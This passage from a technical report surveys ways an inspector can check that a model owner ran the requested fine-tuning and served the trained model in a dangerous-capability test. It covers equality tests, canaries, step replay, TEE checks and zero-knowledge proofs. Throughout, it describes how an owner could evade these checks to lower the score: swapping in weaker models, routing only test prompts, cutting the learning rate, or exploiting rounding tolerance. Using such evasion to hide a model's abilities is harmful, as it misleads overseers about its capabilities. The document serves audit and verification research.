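| Serving | Serves the untrained original or an earlier checkpoint | The model under test is the trained one | Usually down |
| Serving | Serves a compressed copy | The model under test is the trained one | Little change, or down |
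| Serving | Sends selected prompts to a weaker model | The model under test is the trained one | Down |
| Serving | Gives the model undisclosed help from tools or a stronger model | The model under test is the trained one | Up |

Lowering the learning rate is probably the hardest of these changes to notice. Training at a tenth of the intended rate can leave a hidden ability almost intact, as in the earlier made-up example. The job would still run for all three epochs and produce a model that differs from the original. The loss would fall less than it should, but on most services the owner also reports the loss and could misreport it.

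### Why an owner might do it

In a commercial audit, a company may cheat to save computing time or to avoid a finding that delays a launch. A company that only wants to save money has no stake in the test result, so it will use a cheaper substitute wherever it thinks it can avoid detection.

In a contest between states, the owner or its government may want to hide a model's ability to write attacks because it plans to use them, or because an agreement would restrict the model. It may also supply a decoy to keep a rival's inspectors away from its best model, even if that model has no alarming abilities. A government that wants to deter a rival may instead prefer a score that is too high.

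Cost does little to constrain an owner that wants a low score on one kind of attack. It has to swap models only for that attack, so it can run the genuine model whenever a prompt looks like a check and a weakened one whenever a prompt looks like the real test. Most research on substitution instead assumes a company that cheats to cut costs, which must swap models on a fair share of its traffic to save anything.

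### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that later studies of substitution build on. It needs only text, and it works like this:

1. The inspector chooses some prompts, for example 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. It collects ten answers to each prompt from the served model and ten from a reference, meaning a copy of the model it was promised.
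3. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often they have the same token in the same position.
4. It combines the average match rates into a distance between the two models.

The distance is

D = M(reference, reference) + M(served, served) − 2 M(reference, served)

where M is the average match rate for pairs drawn from the two named sets. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that reference answers match each other at 30% of positions, served answers match each other at 34%, and mixed pairs match at 25%. Then D is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.14.

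To test whether chance could explain the distance D between the two sets of answers, the inspector shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the inspector concludes that the models differ.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked version of a model 77.4% of the time. It detected almost every swap between different models, but was less reliable with closely related ones. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, although the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. This weakness matters to an inspector because an owner's most convenient decoy is a smaller or older model from the same family.

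Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate ones

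The 11 services that failed did not necessarily cheat. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its weights less precisely. They also add hidden instructions, penalise repetition, or change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would alter the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may also redirect requests to another version of a model because the first one is busy.

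Deliberate fraud does happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from those of the official models.

The owner's reasons for serving a compressed copy matter if the inspector wants to accuse it of something, but they matter much less for an upper bound. A low score from the compressed copy applies to that copy whether the owner was hiding something or saving memory. The inspector can ask the owner to declare its serving settings before the test, so that the owner will find it harder to call a later departure from them routine.

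### Compression, partial routing and recognised tests

Cai and colleagues tested several detection methods against an owner trying to avoid being caught. Most of the methods that rely on text alone failed to detect a compressed copy of the model. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to identify which of several models wrote a passage, with about 98% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed copy. Asking a model who it is usually revealed its family and developer, but a hidden instruction to claim another identity often prevented this.

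Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. The copy did slightly better than the original on hard science questions.

This is partly good news for the inspector, because it means the change can't bias scores much. But compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test by about five points, and small losses could add up over a long attack. A model that gets each step of a 100-step attack right 99% of the time completes the attack 37% of the time, compared with only 13% if it gets each step right 98% of the time.

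The equality test is weaker when only some of the answers come from a swapped model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed copy and the rest from the genuine model, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the copy. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against similar compression, so its power seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

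An owner can also recognise the test prompts. If the inspector uses a published benchmark or the same 25 Wikipedia paragraphs every time, the owner can send those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, and every check based on known prompts will pass.

Token probabilities show a change of model more clearly than text does because they are very sensitive to the model's weights. But the inspector needs the true model's probabilities for comparison, and many owners disclose few or none. Different hardware and software also produce slightly different probabilities, even with the same weights.

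### Catching small rates of substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to detect owners who use a substitute model for only a small share of answers. It relies on the observation that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

The auditor runs each returned answer through its own copy of the claimed model and calculates

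z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √V

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the *t*-th token is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average value of sₜ expected at that position, and V is the variance of the sum. An answer that came from the claimed model should have a z near zero. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of the whole batch balance out, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and then counts the answers with a z above 3. In one experiment, more than 7 such answers out of 200 triggered the alarm.

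The table shows how often the test detected that an endpoint advertised as Qwen3.8-27B was sending some requests to another model. Each answer was at most 30 tokens long.

| Substitute | Share of requests swapped | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
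| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A swap to a model from another family is easy to detect, but a swap to the previous release of the same model is much harder. One version of that release, served from the developer's own platform, went undetected at least 93% of the time on longer answers, even when it produced a quarter of them. The adapted equality test never detected a 10% swap on short answers with the same number of requests and the same allowance for honest settings.

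On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The calibration had to cover a wide range of honest settings to keep the rate that low. When they left out repetition penalties and similar settings, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time.

Even a low false-alarm rate can undermine an accusation. Suppose one endpoint in 20 secretly routes 10% of its requests to the previous release, and the auditor sends 200 requests. The test catches 33% of the cheating endpoints and, at the honest endpoint with the most false alarms in that experiment, gives a false alarm 3.5% of the time. If every honest endpoint had that rate, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Repeating the audit might not help, because an unusual but honest setting would trigger the alarm again.

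Random swaps at these rates would do little harm to the inspector's test. If the trained model succeeds in 1% of attempts, there is a 13% chance that 200 attempts all fail. If the owner diverts a random tenth of them to a model that always fails, that chance rises only to 16%. An owner that diverts all the attack prompts and only those is a bigger concern. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs or ordinary conversations can't catch that, however many requests it uses. The comparison has to use prompts that the owner can't tell apart from the real test.

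### A new model has no reference

All these comparisons require a trusted copy of the model the inspector was promised, or trusted answers from it. A model that the owner has just fine-tuned exists only on the owner's servers, so the inspector has no independent source of answers to compare with and can't run *API-TAIL* without the weights.

Before training begins, the inspector can use the publicly deployed model as the reference. It collects 250 answers from the public service and 250 from the base model that the owner offers for fine-tuning, then runs the equality test. It should collect the public answers through accounts that the owner can't link to the inspection, or the owner could serve the same weakened model in both places.

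Some services may not let customers query the base model before training it. The inspector could submit the smallest possible job and compare the result, but even a little training can change a model detectably, which could make an honest owner look guilty. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code for 42 steps at a very low learning rate, and their test, using answers to Wikipedia prompts, detected the change more than half the time. The inspector could limit its job to one step by submitting ten examples in a single batch.

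A match shows that the base model the owner offers behaves like the public one on those prompts. The owner could still load different weights when the real job starts. The method also fails for a model the owner uses only internally, because there is no public version to compare it with.

After training, the inspector can compare the model with the original again, this time expecting their answers to differ. If 375 steps on worked attacks leave the answers indistinguishable from the original's, the owner may have skipped the training or served the wrong model. A difference is only weak evidence that the owner did all the training, because training on half the examples would also produce one.

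The inspector can also check whether the trained model has changed by collecting one set of answers as soon as the job finishes and another between attempts at the test server. If the two sets differ, something changed in the meantime. This check would miss a swap made before the first set was collected.

### Twenty random codes

An inspector can use a canary to check, without a reference, whether the owner trained the model on the inspector's file. For example, the inspector could invent 20 server names, give each a random four-digit maintenance code, and include the names and codes in the training file. After training, the inspector asks the model for the 20 codes. A model that wasn't trained on the file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each one.

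The chance of guessing at least one of the 20 codes is about 0.2%. The chance is about 1 in 500,000 for at least two and about 1 in 900 million for at least three. Three correct codes are therefore enough to rule out luck, so the model doesn't have to recall all 20.

This calculation depends on how the inspector chooses the codes. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that most statistical methods for proving that a model saw a text are unsound, because nobody can know how the model would have behaved without it. Random codes, or canaries, avoid this problem if the inspector draws them uniformly and the model has no other way to learn them. The inspector should therefore draw new codes for every job and never mention them in an earlier prompt.

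If the service returns token probabilities, the inspector can also detect codes that the model has only partly learned. The inspector ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them. For a model that was not trained on the codes, the true code has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 100. If ten of the 20 codes rank that high, luck is not a credible explanation, even if the model never outputs a code correctly.

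Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, tried a similar method on OpenAI's service. They planted examples that paired a secret phrase at the end of the prompt with another at the start of the answer. After three epochs on about 1,500 examples, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the right phrase every time. In a separate experiment, a small open-weight model failed to learn the phrase from one or two planted examples but learned it from five. Based on that result, the inspector should put each code in five examples, making 100 lines in all.

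If the model recalls none of the codes, the inspector can't conclude that the owner cheated, because weak but honest training could have the same result. To see how much recall to expect, the inspector can first fine-tune an open-weight model on the same file.

### What recall leaves open

Recall shows that the served model learned from the file, but not that the owner trained the right base model. A weaker model trained on the same file would also pass, and might do better. In Zhang, Pal and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2B reproduced at least 88% of the planted phrases on six of seven datasets, and it beat the larger Llama 2 7B on two of the seven.

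Recall also doesn't show that the training was strong. On four of the datasets, both models had reliably learned the phrases after one epoch, so an owner that ran one epoch instead of three might pass. Zhang, Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't confirm whether the owner used the requested model, how many steps it trained for, or whether it trained all the weights or only an adapter.

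The test is also good at catching an owner that trains on a small random part of the data, so Jin and colleagues seem too harsh when they argue that it catches only owners that skip the training completely. With 50 planted examples among 10,000, and a requirement that half of them work, an owner that picks examples at random has to train on about 35% of the file for a 1% chance of passing, and about 51% for a 50% chance.

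An owner that finds the canaries can train on those lines and ignore the rest. In 2024, GPT-4o failed to find planted phrases except in a set of 100 examples where ten contained them. Current models would probably do better, and invented server names would stand out in a file of worked attacks. The inspector can hide the canaries inside the attacks, for example as port numbers or passwords on the target machine, so that an owner that drops the attacks also loses the canaries.

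Secret phrases can also help an inspector detect selective routing. If the inspector ends its real test prompts with the secret phrase, the trained model should begin each of its 200 attempts with the matching reply. An attempt without that reply may have come from another model. In Zhang, Pal and colleagues' experiments, the models did the task normally after giving the reply.

None of this stops an owner willing to write special software. It has the training file, so it could look up the codes or add the secret reply to a weaker model's answers. Canaries are therefore much better for ruling out carelessness and cost-cutting than for ruling out deliberate deception by a government.

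### What contracts, inspections and penalties add

A contract can require the owner to name the exact model version, declare its serving settings, announce any change, and keep logs and checkpoints for an agreed period. These terms should deal with most ordinary engineering changes, because an honest owner has little reason to break them.

Jin and colleagues propose that the owner publish a checksum of the base model before any fine-tuning contract exists, so that the owner can't prepare a special version for one customer. A government that expects inspections could still prepare a decoy well in advance and publish the decoy's checksum. The inspector also needs evidence that the checksummed model came from the owner's training, for instance by rerunning selected parts of that training, as in *ReplayAudit* (2026).

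Visits to the owner's site make it harder for the owner to deceive inspectors. Inspectors can compare the job's log with the processor time it used, the files on the serving machines and the accounts of engineers they interview separately. A deceptive owner has to make all of these agree, which takes more people, any of whom might talk. Unannounced visits work better because the owner may keep a weakened model on the servers only during the test.

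A penalty deters an owner that weighs costs and benefits if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. If a company would gain $20 million by cheating to avoid a delayed launch, and the inspector has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. The penalty would also have to survive a dispute, which it would not if the evidence were a statistical alarm that is probably false. Logs and preserved checkpoints would be far stronger evidence.

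If the inspector and the owner are in rival states, the owner's government may have ordered the deception and can protect the company from the consequences. The inspecting government can threaten sanctions or withdraw from an agreement, but either would hurt it too, so the owner may doubt that it would act on a suspicion. An inspector might reasonably lower its estimate of interference a good deal when a contract exposes a company to large fines and surprise visits, but much less when a company under the same contract is acting on its government's orders.

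## How an owner could prove that the requested training was run

Canaries and comparisons of outputs give the inspector only indirect evidence about training run on the owner's machines. An owner whose model can't write the attack may want to offer stronger evidence, because a low score does little to clear the model if nobody believes it. The owner can commit in advance to the training it will run, record the run as it happens, and let someone check the record.

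### Committing before the run

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a checksum computed from the data and a secret random number together. Nobody can work backwards from the checksum to the data, and the owner can't find different data that gives the same checksum. If the owner later reveals the data and the random number, anyone can recompute the checksum and compare it with the original.

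Before training, the owner commits to the base model's weights and to every setting, including the actual learning rate, because a multiplier on an undisclosed default doesn't determine the rate. The inspector computes a commitment to its own 2,000 examples by combining their checksums in pairs and repeating this with the results until one checksum remains. The owner can then show that an example belongs to the set by revealing a chain of 11 checksums.

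During the run, the owner commits to the state of the training at regular intervals. At the end, it sends the inspector one checksum that covers the whole record, so that any later change to the record can be detected. The inspector chooses which parts to check only after receiving the checksum, because an owner that knew the choice earlier could run those parts honestly and cheat on the rest.

### The first version and its tolerance for error

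Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, they were the first to formalise a way for a developer to show that it had spent the computation needed to train a model. As Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, the trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which data it used. A verifier loads one saved state, repeats the next *k* steps, and accepts them if the result is within a distance δ of the next saved state.

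The tolerance δ can't be zero, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common number format for AI, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 256 when the processor adds from left to right, because 257 rounds down each time. If it adds the two ones first, the answer is 258. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute parts of a long sum in parallel, and the order of addition can vary between chip types and between runs. The small differences grow as training continues.

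A dishonest owner can exploit the tolerance. One early attack made up a series of saved states so close together that each move fell within δ. It used 100-step stretches and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10%. Fang and colleagues point out that a verifier can block this attack by choosing shorter stretches, but they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. Because the original scheme checked only the largest updates, some of these attacks could steer the verifier towards steps that would pass. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning behaves.

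The tolerance δ is a particular problem for an inspector because fine-tuning often moves the weights very little. If δ is larger than the distance honest training moves the weights in one stretch, an owner could leave the model untrained and still pass.

### Repeating selected steps exactly

*ReplayAudit* removes the tolerance by requiring the repeated steps to match the originals bit for bit. The owner has to use software that always performs operations in the same order, and has to save everything that affects the next step, including the adapter, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. With these precautions, all 2,100 steps repeated in tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were identical to the originals.

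The fixed order slows training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full recording system added 13% to the training time with examples of 512 tokens and 50% with examples of 2,048. The repeated steps must also run on the same type of processor with the same software, so if a Chinese owner trains on Huawei chips, an American inspector can't repeat the steps on Nvidia ones. The need for matching hardware may partly go away, since researchers have reproduced Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

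The main demonstration used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with LoRA for 100 steps and saved every five steps. The researchers planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the weight change's size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. After sealing the record, they drew ten steps at random. The checker accepted the first seven, then rejected step 35 because the recorded weight change was zero but repeating the step produced 0.085. The random check stopped there, after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught those faults too.

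The inspector can also use the sealed reports to choose which steps to check. *ReplayAudit* ranks the steps by how unusual their loss and weight changes are, assigns about 80% of the checks to the top 15%, and spreads the rest over the remaining steps. The researchers calculated how many checks each method would need for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, then timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

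| What the owner changed in a 100-step run | Checks chosen at random | Checks guided by the reports | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Four times the learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Skipped updates at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Random checks are the safer default. None of the five skipped updates ranked among the most unusual steps, so most of the guided checks fell on steps that hadn't been altered. The savings in the other rows are also optimistic, because the researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real inspector wouldn't know. A dishonest owner could also report smooth figures to keep its altered steps out of the top 15%.

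### How many random checks are enough

If the owner altered 5% of the blocks in a record, one random check has a 95% chance of missing them all. For 60 independent checks, the chance that at least one lands on an altered block is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the owner altered only 1% of the run, the same 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding an alteration. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs 299 checks. The number needed for 95% is roughly three divided by the altered share, so it hardly depends on the length of the run.

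An owner that wants to weaken the training has to alter far more than 5% of it. In the earlier made-up example, the log-odds of a proper attempt rise from −8 by 0.03 per step, which gives a 96% success rate after 375 steps. If the owner skips 5% of the steps, the success rate is still 94%. To keep the success rate below 0.1%, the owner has to neutralise about 339 of the 375 steps, and checking two random steps would catch this 99% of the time. Repeating any one step would also expose a learning rate cut to a tenth for the whole run, which is very hard to notice from outside.

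A few decisive changes are much harder to find. Suppose the owner trains honestly for 369 steps, replaces the adapter with an untrained one at step 370, and then finishes honestly. This alters one step but undoes nearly all of the training. If the inspector checks 60 of the 375 steps at random, it has a 16% chance of finding the altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to check 357.

The inspector can close this gap by always checking the end of the run. In the example, 37 or more steps of honest training after a reset are enough to lift the success rate above 0.1%. But the owner could also edit the weights at any step in a way that survives later training. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,048 examples. If the owner skips half the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 99.3% of the time. If the owner instead changes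 10% of the model's parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks catches it only 50% of the time.

They argue that the risk of being caught would alone deter cheating, since one detection would permanently destroy trust in the provider. That is plausible for a company with many customers, but a government that needs to deceive an inspector only once might accept a 50% risk of being caught.

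### Who may hold the saved states

To repeat a step, the checker needs the base weights, the saved states and the training examples. An inspector trusted with all of these could run the training itself and wouldn't need proof from the owner. For a closed model, the check therefore has to happen somewhere both sides accept, such as in a secure room at the owner's site, at a neutral organisation or inside a protected area of a processor.

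Any agreement on storing or erasing the trained model should also cover the saved states, because the later ones may be nearly as good as that model at writing attacks.

### Checking inside protected hardware

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the owner's side to check the training. The training runs on the owner's ordinary GPUs, because protected hardware is slow and has little memory. Training even a small image model entirely inside a TEE took 31 times as long as usual.

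AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. The owner saves the inputs and outputs of each block and sends their checksums to the inspector. After the run, the inspector picks some blocks to check. The TEE loads each one, repeats its calculations and reports whether the results match, so the weights never reach the inspector. The inspector should wait until the run is over because an owner that sees the TEE working during training could learn how often the inspector checks and where.

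Recording slowed full fine-tuning by 11% to 28% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 18% to 36% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Larger blocks reduce this overhead but make small alterations easier to miss. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the TEE took about 48 seconds per block on the Llama model. At that speed, 60 checks of a training run that lasted about four minutes would take 48 minutes, plus up to 15 minutes to prepare the blocks. Several TEEs can share the work, and they don't use any GPUs.

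AFTUNE must again allow for rounding differences, because the TEE runs on a different kind of processor from the one used for training. Jin and colleagues found that an attacker would have to change the weights by far more than the rounding error to plant a backdoor or a chosen wrong answer, but lowering the learning rate may change them by much less. The inspector should therefore have the TEE compare how far the weights moved within each block, as well as where they ended up.

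The same method can check the answers the owner serves. For each of the inspector's 200 attempts, the owner would record the values passing between groups of layers, and the TEE would recompute a sample using the final trained weights. If the owner had sent every attempt to an untrained model, checking a few should reveal it. For this use, bfloat16 rounding errors were large enough to hide a harmful change, so Jin and colleagues recommend the more precise float32 format.

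### Whether a rival would trust the hardware

A TEE shows which code it ran by signing a statement with a secret key built into the chip. The inspector has to trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has extracted the key. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE itself out of scope. A business customer can reasonably ignore such attacks, but in an inspection between rival states, the chip sits in the owner's building, where government engineers could take it apart.

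If the owner is a Chinese company and runs the check on an American processor, it may suspect that American intelligence agencies can read the protected memory, which holds the model's weights. A Chinese processor would ease that fear, but an American inspector would then have little reason to believe the result.

Running every check on one processor from each country would help the inspector, because a false pass would require tampering with both. It would also increase the owner's risk, since a flaw in either processor could expose the weights. The two sides could reduce this risk by choosing the processors at random from commercial stock, sealing them together in a room without a network connection, and destroying them afterwards. These steps would make it hard to get the weights out of the building through a hidden back door.

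### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in hardware. It lets the owner convince the inspector that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or anything else about the calculation. The owner first rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers and commits to every value in them. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The inspector can check such a sum with a procedure called sumcheck, sending random challenges to the owner, whose answers each halve the size of the remaining problem. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. An owner that cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

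Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built a system of this kind for LoRA fine-tuning. Proving one step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The inspector's part took less than four seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step.

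The inspector's run processes 6,000 examples, counting repeats. At Liao and colleagues' speeds for the 13-billion-parameter model, one GPU would take 17 days to prove the whole run, or 56 days if it had to compute every commitment from scratch. Proving only 60 randomly chosen steps would cut this to between three and nine days. Several GPUs could also prove different steps in parallel.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report much lower overhead in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their proofs also show that each training example belongs to the committed dataset and that the optimiser used the agreed settings. When they secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds with a rank-16 adapter. The system then merged the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop could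 check in a fifth of a second.

At those speeds, the inspector's 375 steps would take two to three hours, but Akgül and colleagues don't give the size of their base model. If they used their standard batch of 64 examples, they were several hundred times faster per example than Liao and colleagues. A small base model might explain part of that gap. Until someone repeats the measurement on a model of known size, the slower figures are a better basis for planning.

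Long examples require even more time and memory. Xia and colleagues ran the *zkLoRA* software on a 13-billion-parameter model with inputs of 64 to 2,048 tokens. The part of the proof that covers the frozen weights took about 12 seconds at every length, but the part that covers the intermediate values grew from 7 to 68 seconds. At 2,048 tokens, the step no longer fitted on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and needed one with 80. Worked attacks of 100,000 tokens would be nearly 50 times as long as the longest input they tested.

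Rewriting the training to use whole numbers also changes it slightly. Akgül and colleagues trained models this way, and their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2% to 3% higher than that of normally trained models. This difference is probably too small to explain 200 failed attacks.

An inspector may not need a proof of the whole training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the owner proves only how well the model predicts it. The proof would take an estimated 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, however long the training was. The estimate adds up separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

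The owner could prove the model's loss on attacks that the inspector had kept out of the training file, once before training and once after. The inspector would then know how far the loss fell without relying on the owner's figures. These proofs can't show how the owner trained the model, but a loss that hardly moved would reveal weak training.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that the requested training turned the committed weights into the finished model, not that those weights belong to the model the owner sells or uses. An owner could commit to a decoy trained on filtered data, fine-tune it exactly as requested, and pass every check.

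Suppose decoys of this kind account for half of the one-in-five chance of interference in the running example, and a proof rules out the other half. The probability of a hidden capability after a low score then falls from 9.4% to 5.9%. Without any interference, it would be 2.2%.

A proof also doesn't show whether the training was strong enough. If the inspector asked for a learning rate that was too low, the proof only shows that the owner used it. The inspector therefore still needs positive controls. It can run them through the same proven procedure, which makes a failed control easier to interpret because the owner could not have caused the failure by weakening the training.

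The model that answers the inspector's prompts may also differ from the one the proven run produced. Besides AFTUNE's checks on served answers, the owner could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the two match. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. If each attempt produced 3,000 tokens, proving all 200 attempts at that rate would take about three days. They also cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second. At that speed, the same 200 attempts would take about three hours.

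### How close the methods are to a frontier model

| | Repeating steps | Checks inside a TEE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model fine-tuned in the tests | 14 billion parameters | 14 billion | 13 billion |
| Extra cost to the owner | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion parameters | Training 11% to 36% slower, plus large amounts of storage | About 1,000 times the training step |
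| What the checker sees | Weights, saved states and examples | Only the result, outside the TEE | Only the proof |
| What the inspector has to trust | The machine that repeats the steps | The chip's maker and the chip's physical security | The mathematics and the proof software |

Repeating training steps is the closest to practical use, because it needs little beyond the owner's normal training software and enough care to make the results identical. The largest open-weight models have around three trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in these tests. Their training spreads each step over hundreds of processors, which makes it harder to enforce a fixed order of operations. An owner who accepted the slowdown could probably still enforce one for a short fine-tuning run. Agreeing on a room and a set of machines for the checks would be harder.

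AFTUNE's design should extend to large models, since a TEE only has to hold one block at a time. The checks would be slow on ordinary processors, though they could run in parallel. The design may be the most convenient option for a domestic regulator that trusts the chip's maker. Between rival states, the disagreement over hardware would probably delay adoption longer than the engineering would.

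Zero-knowledge proofs would suit rivals best but are the furthest from use. The proving software has been tested on 13 billion parameters and short texts, and nobody has shown that it would work on a three-trillion-parameter model, which is more than 200 times larger. If it did, and GPU time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the inspector's whole run would take between 11 and 35 years of GPU time, or roughly $300,000 to $900,000 at $3 an hour. A government could afford that, and 1,000 GPUs could finish within two weeks.
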